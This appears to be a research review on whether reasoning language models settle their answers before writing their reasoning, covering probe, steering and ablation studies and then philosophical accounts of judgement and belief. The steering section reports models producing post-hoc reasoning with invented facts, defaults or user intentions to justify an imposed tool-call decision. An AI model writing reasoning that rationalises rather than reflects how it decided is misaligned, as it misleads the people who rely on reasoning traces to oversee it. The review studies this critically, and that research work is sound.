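
| Task | Reasoning removed | Misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical Deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were on the sports task. So for most of these questions, the models could reach the same answer without writing anything first.

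On the anachronisms task, written reasoning hardly improved accuracy, but misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. A model can evidently form an answer early and still abandon it when the written reasoning supports a different one, even if the early answer has some causal influence on the final answer.

The test shows that text can determine the answer, but not that the model's own unedited text normally does. The rates also don't cleanly measure how firmly a model holds its answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32% of its sports answers when its reasoning was missing but only 16% when it was misleading. Some of the edited chains may have been unconvincing or may still have contained enough correct information for the model to recover.

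Written reasoning can also outweigh the prompt. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* combined the prompt from one decision with about the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. At all three lengths, the models gave the action that matched the reasoning an average probability of about 60% or more, and the one that matched the prompt less than 17%. At the longest length, the top choice matched the reasoning in 68.9% of cases. The borrowed reasoning may have described its own situation as well as arguing for an action, in which case the models were also choosing between two sets of facts.

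### Steering decisions about tools

Esakkiraja and colleagues also built their steering vector from averages taken before the reasoning. They took the average for examples where the model went on to call a tool and subtracted the average for examples where it did not. They added the vector to encourage a call ("inject") or subtracted it to prevent one ("suppress"). Each test used 100 new cases in which the model normally did the opposite of what the steering was meant to produce.

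| Decisions flipped at the highest strength | Suppress | Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The highest strength was 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations were much larger and the researchers went up to 30. The two rows for that model are therefore not directly comparable.

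As a control, steering with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true/false task flipped no decisions. This is better evidence of a targeted effect than a comparison with random directions that themselves flip up to half the answers. It also suggests that steering at this strength does not by itself make the models behave erratically.

One request was "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play the song. Under steering, it reasoned that the user might want to play the song, that the available function set the volume, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100. Another user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the probe gave a tool call a probability of 99.92%. Under suppression, the model's reasoning considered whether it needed the state as well as the city, ran almost three times as long,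 and ended with a request for more information.

Steering often made the reasoning longer even when the decision stayed the same. When suppression failed to change Qwen3-4B's decision on When2Call, the reasoning grew from an average of 208 tokens to 477. When injection failed, the length hardly changed. Cases where the decision flipped had longer reasoning before steering in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, although the difference was negligible in one. Steering may therefore work mainly on decisions that were already close.

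Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the reasoning with and without steering and assigned each pair to one of six categories. They agreed on 161 flips towards calling a tool. In 108 of these (67%), the steered reasoning contained invented support, such as a fact, a default value or something the user had supposedly intended. In another 48 (30%), it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it for a weak reason.

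The judges agreed on 88 of the flips away from calling a tool and found invented support in only four of them. Most of the rest involved longer hesitation, wavering between the two actions, or a fluent argument for not calling. Invented support may be more common in flips toward calling because a tool call needs specific inputs, so the model often has to make something up to produce an unjustified call, whereas it can decline just by finding a reason for doubt. The judges also knew which way the researchers had steered the model, which could have influenced their labels.

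Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalises a decision that steering has imposed. But they applied the steering vector while the model read the prompt, while it reasoned and while it produced its decision, so the invented support could either rationalise a decision already made or be how steering changed the decision. One result suggests that the reasoning text helps change the decision. At the highest strength, steering flipped Qwen3-4B's decision in 18 to 29% of cases with its reasoning mode off, compared with 26 to 62% with it on. If steering acted only on the final choice, reasoning should not make it more effective. However, a longer response also gives the vector more tokens to act on.

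### A preference that barely moves

Zhang and colleagues tested whether steering could change δ, the difference between the scores of the phrases for "yes" and "no". They pushed the vector at the latest token in a direction that predicts δ and recalculated δ. At the highest strength, 68% of the states moved the intended way, but the average shift was only 0.115. Before steering, δ was on average about 2.58 from an even split. A shift of 0.115 toward an even split would lower the probability of the preferred answer from about 93.0% to 92.2%.

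The intervention changed the preferred answer in 1.6% of states. In a small test where the model went on to write its response, the intervention changed no final answers. It therefore had a slight effect on the model's preference but did not control the answer.

This experiment leaves open whether δ affects the answer. Testing that would require reversing the preference and then checking whether the written answer changed too. Here the preference almost never reversed, so there was little reason to expect the final answers to change. The shift grew with steering strength, so stronger steering might have reversed the preference. The model may also hold the relevant information at earlier tokens, which this intervention did not alter, or recalculate the verdict from the sums it writes.

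A related test shows more clearly that intervening where information is easy to decode can have little effect. Zhang and colleagues identified the attention heads whose outputs best predicted δ, with correlations of up to 0.969. Steering these heads shifted δ by 0.026 on average, less than the 0.070 shift from steering randomly chosen heads in the same way. Both effects are small. The preference may depend on many heads at once, in which case changing only the best predictors would make little difference.

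### Reversing the answer's direction

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to take the answer out of the model's state. They used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct answer during the reasoning, and then tested whether this signal mattered with an ablation, an intervention that removes something. If h is the residual stream at the final token position and d is the output matrix's vector for the correct answer token, scaled to length 1, the ablated state is

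h̃ = h − α(h · d)d.

The product h · d measures how far the state points towards the answer token. Taking the product of both sides with d shows what remains:

h̃ · d = (1 − α)(h · d).

Setting α = 1 completely removes the component along the answer's direction. But Li and colleagues also used strengths of 3, 5 and 10, which reverse the component and make it up to nine times as large. For example, a component of 2 becomes −4, −8 or −18. The state then points strongly away from the answer token, which can make the model avoid that token even if it had no earlier preference for it.

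The researchers reported results for the strength that changed the answer's probability most, and they acknowledged that this may overstate the effect. They applied the method at four depths in two Qwen2.5 models and two versions of those models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table gives the share of answers that switched between correct and incorrect at the depths where that share was lowest and highest.

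| Model | MATH-500 | ProsQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7–23% | 5–8% | 0–7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5–12% | 25–38% | 0–5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5–25% | 10–30% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10–40% | 10–55% | 5–10% |

The largest effect, 55%, is 11 of 20 problems, because Li and colleagues tested the larger models on only 20 problems per benchmark. It came from ProsQA, a planning task with made-up words such as "wumpus" and "impus". In this task, the answer token can be a word fragment that the model needs throughout its reasoning. In one response at strength 10, the model kept its sentences intact but wrote "wumpu" for "wumpus". In others, at strengths of 5 and 10, the text broke down into repeated fragments of the answer. In such cases, the model may have answered wrongly only because it could no longer write the words it needed.

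Li and colleagues' description of the method includes no comparison with equally large changes in random directions, so it is hard to tell a specific effect from general damage. They also limited the new responses to 256 tokens, and a reasoning model might not finish within that limit. This would inflate the rates unless the original answers had the same limit.

The model may already have chosen its answers on GPQA-Diamond, even though the effects there were small. Li and colleagues suggest that it represents these answers in a more distributed way. It could also represent its choice by the option's content or position instead of its letter, so removing the letter's direction would not remove the choice.

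### An intervention before the reasoning begins

The designs support different causal claims, mainly because they change different parts of the process.

| Intervention | What it changes | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues, steering | Every token after the prompt, including the answer | A direction found before the reasoning can change the answer when added later |
| Cox and colleagues, edited text | The written reasoning | Text can override an answer that the model could reach without it |
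| Esakkiraja and colleagues | The prompt, the reasoning and the decision | The tool-call direction specifically influences decisions, possibly through the text |
| Zhang and colleagues | The state at the latest token | The current preference is slightly sensitive to steering |
| Li and colleagues | The answer token's direction at the final position | Strong interference with that direction can change whether the answer is correct |

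None of them shows that the state before the reasoning causes the answer. Showing this would require an intervention that stops before the first reasoning token. With the Mbappé prompt, it could work as follows.

1. Let the model read the prompt, and push the state at the colon towards "implausible".
2. In one copy of the run, force an answer immediately to check that the push has reversed the model's preference.
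3. In another copy, let the model write its reasoning and answer with no further steering.
4. Repeat the test with equally large pushes in unrelated directions, and check that the model can still reason.

If the final answer changed much more often than in the control, the state at the colon would have a causal influence on it. Researchers could then find out how that influence works by giving the steered model the reasoning it writes without steering, and the unsteered model the reasoning it writes after steering. The early state works through the text if the answer matches the swapped reasoning, whereas there is a route that bypasses the text if the answer matches the state at the colon.

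A negative result would be harder to interpret, because later tokens could still rebuild the model's original preference from the positions where the prompt mentions Mbappé and the tackle. Researchers would need to repeat the test with a change that covers more of the prompt.

Such brief interventions are feasible. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) replaces the state at the last token of a prompt with one from a chain of thought, then lets the model continue normally. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also intervenes only at the last prompt token, in three late layers. But both papers use prompts that ask for an immediate answer, so they don't test whether an altered state persists through reasoning.

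The effect of steering a model can depend heavily on timing. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), steering made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct start its response to a mathematics problem with "Let" instead of a number, which led it to reason step by step. Steering a single internal feature had much less effect when applied any later than the first token.

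*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* comes closer to the missing experiment. At the end of each answer option in the prompt, it finds a direction that represents whether the model considers that option correct. Steering with this direction makes the model invent reasoning for the chosen option. This would be direct evidence that a state formed before the reasoning can determine the answer, if the effect persists when the steering is confined to the options and is larger than the effect of a matched control. The study also finds that post-hoc reasoning is less common on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, where the models would have less of an answer before they start reasoning.

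## What else an answer probe may be reading

Much of the evidence for early answers comes from probes, so it matters what information a successful probe uses. Researchers train each probe to predict one target, such as the final answer, from vectors at one kind of position, using one classifier design, and its accuracy applies only to that combination. The probes in *Why2Speak*, for example, predicted whether an assistant would speak up or stay silent in a group conversation. Probes trained on short reconstructed exchanges did little better than chance on full conversations, although the model and the decision were the same.

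### Probes that do the work themselves

A probe with many adjustable weights can succeed by doing part of the task itself. If a vector encodes the digits 2 and 3, a large enough probe can learn to output 5 even if the model has not added them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this capacity. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared, and trained probes of the same design to predict those tags. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

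selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network with 1,000 hidden units could have learned almost any labelling of the words. Its 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

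Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer only because it makes the word easier to identify. Studies that locate an answer in whichever layer has the most accurate probe could choose the wrong layer for a similar reason.

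*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the random labels in control tasks isolate what the probe itself learns. Each label depends on the word it is assigned to, and the vectors encode that word's identity, so a high control score may partly reflect the vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how few bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule gets a worse score on this measure, even if it ends up accurate.

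Memorisation is a smaller problem for answer probes because researchers usually test them on questions they were not trained on. The greater risk, as with the Mbappé prompt, is that the vector holds only relevant facts and the probe has learned which answer those facts usually lead to.

### Uneven labels and telltale formats

A probe can also look accurate because one label is much more common than the other. In the *Why2Speak* data, the assistant should speak at only about 13% of the decision points. If the model behaved correctly, a probe that always predicted silence would be right about 87% of the time, but its AUC would be only 0.5. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* has a similar imbalance. It balances the two classes in training and reports AUC.

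Labels can also coincide with an irrelevant feature of the data. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to tell apart deductive, inductive and abductive questions (abduction means inferring the best explanation). The probe was 100% accurate, but each type of question came from its own dataset, so a probe that recognised only the dataset would have done just as well.

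The researchers then removed everything in the vectors that they could predict linearly from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%, and they concluded that the probe had detected only the format. This conclusion is too strong, because the dataset and the type of reasoning coincide perfectly in this experiment. Removing one removes the other, so the result cannot show whether the probe was detecting the format or the type of reasoning.

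*Why2Speak* had a comparable problem because many of its examples of silence came from a different source than its examples of speaking. When the comparison included only examples from the same source, the probe's score before the reasoning fell close to that of a classifier given only the text.

### The name about to be written

A model working through a puzzle with five candidates might write, "Rule 2 points to Dana, but rule 4 excludes her, so it must be Omar." Just before each name, the vector has to contain whatever the remaining layers need to produce that name. Because Omar is also the final answer, a probe that predicts "Omar" just before the model writes it may have detected the model's conclusion or only its next word.

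*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that this follows almost by definition in the last layer, because the next-token scores are computed directly from that vector. Other work finds that a model's vectors contain more information about the text immediately ahead than about later text. Xu and colleagues trained a model on their tasks and found that a probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. Accuracy generally declined for tokens further ahead.

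Han and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the final answer from the imminent mention, the candidate the model is about to name. All three authors work at ThakiCloud, which calls itself an AI infrastructure platform company (*KCD Seoul 2025*, 2025). Their preprint dates from November 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it. They chose the main analysis before running it, but the record of that plan is not public.

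Their puzzles have several candidates that play the same role in the problem and appear in random order, so surface features don't reveal the answer. The models reasoned in ordinary text, with any special reasoning mode switched off, and the researchers kept only the responses that reached the correct answer. In each response, they looked for the first wrong candidate the model named before naming the right one, and took the vector at the token just before that name. They trained two probes of the same small design on these vectors, one to predict the name about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

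The two targets need different baselines. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The name about to appear is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that could only exclude the right one would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. With five candidates, the baselines are 20% and 25%. Han and colleagues define the emission gap as the difference between the two probes' gains over their baselines:

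gap = [accuracy(next name) − mean of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(final answer) − mean of 1/K].

For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives

(96.6 − 23.4) − (22.1 − 18.6) = 73.2 − 3.5 = 69.7 percentage points.

The researchers report 69.6. The table adds their results for a second model and for Logical Deduction puzzles with five or seven objects. Baselines are in brackets. The accuracies are medians over three training runs, so the gap can differ slightly from the one calculated from the rounded figures.

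| Model and task | Positions | Next name | Final answer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, synthetic puzzles | 353 | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, synthetic puzzles | 308 | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 379 | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 51.1 |

The Logical Deduction result is weaker evidence because it includes positions after the model had named the right answer. Only 61 positions came before that point, too few to use alone under the researchers' own rule.

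On the synthetic puzzles, the final-answer probes scored slightly above their baselines, but they could have done so without detecting the answer. The name about to appear is never the answer in this sample, so a probe that only ruled out that name would be right about 23.4% of the time for Qwen and 24.4% for Llama. The actual probes scored 22.1% and 24.0%.

### Checks on the result

The vectors in the main test came from the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B, where information about the next token is bound to dominate, so Han and colleagues repeated the test at earlier layers. The next name was already readable at layer 20. The final answer was not readable at any layer they tried, with scores between 19.6% and 21.2% at layers 20, 24 and 28.

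The probe could read the final answer only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion, and its accuracy fell from 85.7% one token before the name to 38.9% two tokens after it. This drop fits a signal for producing the name better than a representation of a settled conclusion, which would have no obvious reason to fade once the model had stated it.

A low score for the final answer could mean that the probe was too insensitive to detect it. To test this, the researchers planted a signal by adding the correct candidate's vector to the model's state at three strengths, retraining the probe each time.

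| Final-answer accuracy on the synthetic puzzles | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full-strength signal | 97.5% | 86.7% |
| One tenth | 31.7% | 28.9% |
| About one thirtieth | 24.9% | 21.7% |
| Nothing planted | 22.1% | 24.0% |

The probe could therefore detect an answer stored in this form even when the signal was fairly weak. But the model might store its answer in a different form, and the test didn't measure how well the probe would detect that. On Logical Deduction, the probe missed the planted signal at one tenth of full strength, so its failure to find the answer there is weaker evidence that the answer was absent.

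Han and colleagues also tested four sizes of probe, the largest with 6.3 million weights, on vectors from before the reasoning began. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30.0% with the smallest probe to 95.9% with the largest, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, around the chance rate of 17.6%. The larger probes memorised more of the training puzzles but learned nothing that carried over to new ones. Han and colleagues did not repeat this check at the positions just before a name, where a larger probe might do better.

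The experiment shows that an upcoming name can be easy to decode where the final answer is not. It does not show that published answer probes were detecting upcoming names, because its two probes were trained separately and the next name was never the answer at the chosen positions. The puzzles also take several steps to solve, so the model may not have worked out the right candidate when it first mentions a wrong one. In that case, there would be no final answer to decode.

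MMLU questions mostly test recall, which should make an early answer more likely. Han and colleagues used a probe to look for the model's eventual choice at the end of an MMLU prompt. Their first probe failed to detect a planted signal, so they treated that attempt as uninformative. They then gave each of the four option positions its own artificial code, and the probe recovered a code planted at one tenth of full strength 88.2% of the time. On the model's unaltered states, it was right 26.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing and 27.6% for always choosing the most common position. Boppana and colleagues did find early answers on MMLU, but with other models and probes that combine many tokens. The negative result therefore covers one layer, one position in the prompt and one way of encoding the answer.

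### The opposite result on MMLU

Han and colleagues next used a method closer to Boppana and colleagues'. They gave MMLU questions to Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and trained attention probes that could use all the text so far. The next-mention target was now the first option letter the model would mention within the next 64 tokens. They compared the two targets at every position where that letter differed from the model's final answer, and this time they kept responses that ended on a wrong answer.

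The order reversed, with the probe for the final answer gaining more over its baseline than the probe for the next letter. At layer 22, the next-letter probe beat its baseline of always choosing the most common letter by 23.0 percentage points, while the final-answer probe beat its own by 62.8. At layer 31, the gains were 17.3 and 57.6 points. The result held in every training run, and the researchers had fixed the rules for this test before generating its data.

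Unplanned further analyses suggest that the final-answer probe was detecting a real signal. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5% of the time. Copying the most recently mentioned letter would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points. Before the model had referred to any option by letter, the probe beat the baseline by 40.2 points.

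The last of these figures matters most for early commitment, since no letter was yet available to copy. But a model can discuss an option's content without giving its letter, and a probe that covers the whole text could detect that. Comparing the probe with a text monitor, as Boppana and colleagues did, would help rule this out.

The size of the reversal is also hard to interpret. The final answer stays the same throughout a response, so a probe can pool many tokens to identify it, but it has to track the next letter as it changes. Even guessing the best single letter for each question would predict the next mention correctly only 57.7% of the time. The gap between the probes therefore does not measure how much information the model holds about each target.

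Two earlier attempts at this follow-up had failed their own checks. In a related test, also on multiple-choice questions, Han and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and probes limited to the latest 64 tokens. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it would not choose, the probes predicted the next letter 79.4% of the time and the final one 30.3% of the time, similar to the results on the puzzles. But a probe trained on shuffled next-letter labels still scored 42.6%, well above the expected 33.3%. Models tend to discuss options in order, so the next letter is partly predictable from the order alone. The researchers did not count this result as support for their main finding.

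### Why the two results remain unreconciled

The puzzle and MMLU experiments differ in model, task, positions, probe type and whether the reasoning mode was on, so any of these could explain the reversal. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model and task by running both models on both tasks with the method from the MMLU experiment.

| | Synthetic puzzles | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | No result: most next-name probes failed to train | Final answer easier to read (exploratory) |
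| Qwen3-8B | No result: next-name probes failed the training check | Final answer easier to read |

On the puzzles, only 2 of 12 next-name probes for Qwen3.5-4B improved during a diagnostic run. With Qwen3-8B, one probe at each layer ended with a higher training error than it started with, so the rules did not allow any result. The names may still have been present in the vectors, because a probe that has not learned its task cannot show that information is missing. Simpler probes found the names easily in Qwen3.5-4B in the original experiment, although reasoning mode was off.

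The result for Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU is exploratory because its probes had also failed a preliminary training check, which the researchers later relaxed. At layer 19, the gain over baseline was 35.6 points larger for the final answer than for the next letter. The average difference at layer 27 was much smaller, but one of the three training runs there included a final-answer probe that had not trained properly.

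Even so, this result makes the choice of model a less likely explanation for the reversal, because the same small model favoured the next name on the puzzles and the final answer on MMLU. The kind of question is a plausible cause, since answers to recall questions were also easier to decode before any reasoning. But the positions, probes and reasoning mode changed along with the questions, so that explanation is untested too.

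### Changing the next name

Han and colleagues also intervened on Qwen3.5-4B while it solved the synthetic puzzles. They first steered its state at layer 20 in the direction that would most increase the probe's score for a different candidate. Steering just before the name of a wrong candidate changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. As a check, they applied the same steering at the point where the model writes its final answer. A working method should have some effect there, but this one changed none of 400 answers. Because the method failed this check, the experiment can't show whether the decoded state causes the answer.

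They then replaced the whole layer-20 vector instead of adding a direction to it. Suppose the model is about to write "Dana" and has mentioned "Priya" elsewhere in the same reasoning. They replaced the vector just before "Dana" with the one from just before "Priya". The model wrote the other name in 70.0% of 397 cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement vector came from a random position in the same text. Using the vector from before another mention of "Dana" left the name unchanged 98.2% of the time, so the effect depends on which candidate the vector belongs to.

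This shows that the vector just before a name strongly influences which name comes next. That is roughly what we would expect, because the later layers have to produce the name from that vector. It does not isolate a separate signal for the decision, because swapping the whole vector changes everything in it at once.

The final answer changed in only 0.5% of the swapped cases, against 0.3% without a swap. This does not show that the next name and the final answer are independent, because the experiment was exploratory and did not define in advance how small an effect would count as none. The model could also still see the puzzle and its earlier reasoning, so it may have recovered from a misplaced name.

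### Controls for a claim of commitment

Han and colleagues recommend several controls that are easy to run, and more follow from the other studies. Anyone who claims that a model has committed to an answer should report the following.

- The baseline for the exact target, with AUC or balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each label) if the labels are uneven.
- The score of a classifier that sees only the text available at that point, and a comparison within a single dataset or question format.
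- The score of the same kind of probe on shuffled or random labels, and at unrelated positions in the same text.
- A choice of layer that does not use the test questions.
- The score of a probe for the next candidate that the model will name, at the same positions, and whether the final answer is still readable when the two differ.
- For a negative result, evidence that the probe trained properly and can detect a planted signal of known strength.
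- For a causal claim, evidence that the intervention can change the answer at the point where the model writes it.

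## What philosophers require of a judgement

A state that passed all of these checks would contain the model's eventual answer and help to produce it. It might still not be a judgement that the answer is correct. That depends on what judging is, which philosophers have long debated.

### Grasping, judging and asserting

The German logician Gottlob Frege used "thought" for the content of a statement, the part that can be true or false. In an unpublished draft of 1897, excerpted in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he wrote that "we can think without making a judgement", and he distinguished grasping a thought from judging it (inwardly recognising it as true) and asserting it (communicating that recognition to others).

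Questions are the clearest case of grasping a thought without judging it to be true. Someone who asks whether the sentence about Mbappé is plausible must grasp the thought that it is plausible in order to understand their own question. Adding the word "true" doesn't turn a thought into a judgement either. Frege pointed out that "It is true that 2 is prime" expresses the same thought as "2 is prime", and an actor can say either sentence without judging anything. A vector that combined "B" with "correct" could therefore be part of a question the model is still considering.

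A probe could still predict the answer at that stage. Similarly, if a detective usually ends up accusing the first person they suspect, anyone who could detect that suspicion could predict most accusations before the detective has judged anyone guilty.

Some philosophers have not separated grasping from judging in this way. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), an approach that began with Aristotle treats judging as affirming or denying one thing of another, so that affirming whiteness of snow results in the judgement that snow is white. Descartes instead held that the intellect supplies a complete content and that judging it is an act of will. A state that combines "plausible" with the sentence need not be a judgement, because combining them does not amount to affirming that the sentence is plausible. The question "Is the sentence plausible?" also combines them but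 affirms nothing.

### Judgement as an act, belief as a state

*Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman, 2005) uses "acceptance" for any attitude of regarding something as true, including assuming a premise for the sake of argument and imagining a scene. Belief differs from assuming and imagining because evidence and reasoning regulate it, at least to some extent, and because a belief is correct only if it is true. A false assumption can still be appropriate if it helps the argument.

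For Shah and Velleman, a judgement is a mental act of affirming a proposition with the aim of getting its truth or falsity right. A judgement typically produces a belief, which is a state. A traveller may judge at 9:05 that the train has left and go on believing it all morning, even while thinking about something else.

The aim matters because people also affirm things when they tell stories or make conjectures. The same difficulty arises for language models because they continue text of every kind. A model writing a story in which Mbappé plays basketball might have a state that leads it to call the tackle implausible, without changing how it would answer questions about the real footballer.

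Even aiming at truth may not be enough for a judgement, since a quiz contestant who guesses also hopes to be right. Ernest Sosa distinguishes judging from guessing by arguing that a judgement aims, roughly, at being right through competence, which is more than being correct. In *A simpler model of judgment*, Peacocke (2024) rejects this argument and two others, and defends the view that judgement aims only at correctness. The distinction matters in practice when a model is forced to answer at once, because it will produce its best guess even if it has not settled on an answer.

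A judgement can also fail to produce a belief. Shah and Velleman describe a passenger who reasons to the conclusion that the plane will not crash and still believes it will. Beliefs can arise without any deliberate act, for instance through perception. A lasting state in a model is therefore weak evidence that an act of judgement produced it.

In another of their examples, someone adds a long column of numbers and gets 1,234. This person regards the total as true but wants to check it first, and so holds it as a hypothesis. Holding a false hypothesis is permissible while the testing continues, but a false belief is incorrect from the start. The person can later stop checking and "rest content for now", and the hypothesis then becomes a belief. A reasoning model that is still checking a result it has written down could hold that result as a hypothesis or as a belief, and its preferred answer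 would be the same in both cases.

### Settling a question

In *Controlling Attitudes*, Hieronymi (2004) explains belief through the question it answers. On this account, a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. In a murder case, the butler's wish for revenge bears on whether he is guilty. Someone who finds such considerations convincing settles the question and thereby believes the answer.

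Other considerations bear only on whether a belief would be good to have. Suppose your life depends on giving convincing testimony that the butler is innocent, and you are a terrible liar. You then have an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent, but it isn't evidence that he is. In *Believing at Will*, Hieronymi (2009) argues that nobody can become committed to an answer by finding convincing reasons unless they take those reasons to settle the question.

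A language model might favour an answer because similar answers earned rewards in training, or because the user seems to want it. Neither reason bears on whether the answer is correct. Such a preference could be strong and stable without being the model's answer to the question in the prompt.

An artificial origin does not rule out belief, though. Hieronymi allows that a science-fictional pill might make someone believe a claim, as long as the person then takes the claim to be true in the ordinary way. By the same reasoning, a state that researchers create by steering could in principle be a belief, depending on how it works afterwards.

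Hieronymi disagrees with Shah and Velleman about the nervous passenger. She thinks that nobody can answer a question positively and still fail to believe the answer, so the passenger has not really settled the question. If she is right, finding no belief-like state in a model just after a supposed judgement is evidence that no judgement took place. If Shah and Velleman are right, the model could have made the judgement without forming such a state.

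### Two meanings of commitment

Philosophers use "commitment" to mean something different from the pattern measured in language models. In *Controlling Attitudes*, to be committed to a claim is to take it to be true in a way that leaves one answerable to certain questions and criticisms. If you believe the butler did it, others can ask for your evidence and point out that you also said he was in Paris that night. A similar idea is central to Robert Brandom's theory of assertion, in which anyone who asserts a claim becomes responsible for justifying it if challenged.

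The measured pattern involves no such answerability. A roulette ball settles when it drops into a pocket, but nobody can ask it for reasons. A person can also be answerable for a claim without showing the pattern. A witness who identifies a suspect at noon and withdraws the claim at one o'clock was answerable for it at noon, but the pattern would be absent because the answer changed.

Recording a model's activations cannot by itself show that the model is answerable for anything. Frege compared the movement of atoms in the brain to eddies in a river, which are neither true nor false because they are processes. Truth and falsity belong to contents, and criticism makes sense only where a standard of correctness applies.

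Shah and Velleman argue that the facts sometimes don't settle whether an attitude is a belief. Their example is a philosopher who has long regarded a colleague as an adversary and wonders whether this is a belief or a useful fantasy. They think the philosopher has to decide whether to hold the attitude to the standard of truth. Experiments on models can therefore address only the descriptive part of their account, namely whether the model regards something as true and whether evidence regulates that attitude.

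### When a network state represents something

A state must represent something about the answer to be a judgement that the answer is B. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria for representation in neural networks that Harding proposed in 2023.

1. Information: the pattern of activations carries information about some property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
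3. Misrepresentation: the activations can misrepresent the property.

The first criterion alone is too easy to meet. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it. Information in this sense is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, so it is always true, whereas a representation can be false.

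*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the three criteria to a small network that compares two pairs of items, such as faces with different expressions. The task is to determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. An intermediate variable normally indicates whether the second pair matches, and the network uses it to produce its output. If that variable indicates a match when the faces in that pair differ, the network has misrepresented them, and this mistake helps explain why its output is wrong.

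*Representation in large language models* accepts criteria close to the first two but rejects the third. Harding, like the philosopher Nicholas Shea, wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. The paper's reply is that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. That may be right for representation in general, but a test for judgement must include it, because a judgement is correct only if its content is true.

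Whether a state is mistaken depends on what it represents. A state that represented "I am going to answer B" would be mistaken if the model answered C. A judgement that B is the correct answer would be mistaken only if B were incorrect, whatever the model went on to write. When an answer probe forecasts the wrong answer, the probe is mistaken, but the model may not have represented anything falsely.

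In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for counting a representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy is how well the representation matches the facts, and coherence is how well its contents fit together. A state that indicated a 90% chance that the Mbappé sentence is plausible and an 80% chance that it is implausible would be incoherent, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Uniformity is whether the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, and use is whether the representation affects what the model does. They draw on experiments that show the limits of applying any of these criteria alone.

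Shah and Velleman require the state to be under the influence of evidence, which it would not be if its content had no connection with the facts. Beliefs can be false, but a state can meet this accuracy requirement and still sometimes be wrong if it is usually right where the model has good information.

A model could meet these standards for belief without judging anything in response to the current prompt. It could have formed a standing representation in training that Mbappé is a footballer, before anyone asked about a tackle. A judgement about the sentence would be a further event, in which the model combined such information and reached a verdict.

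### Doubts about looking for an inner judgement

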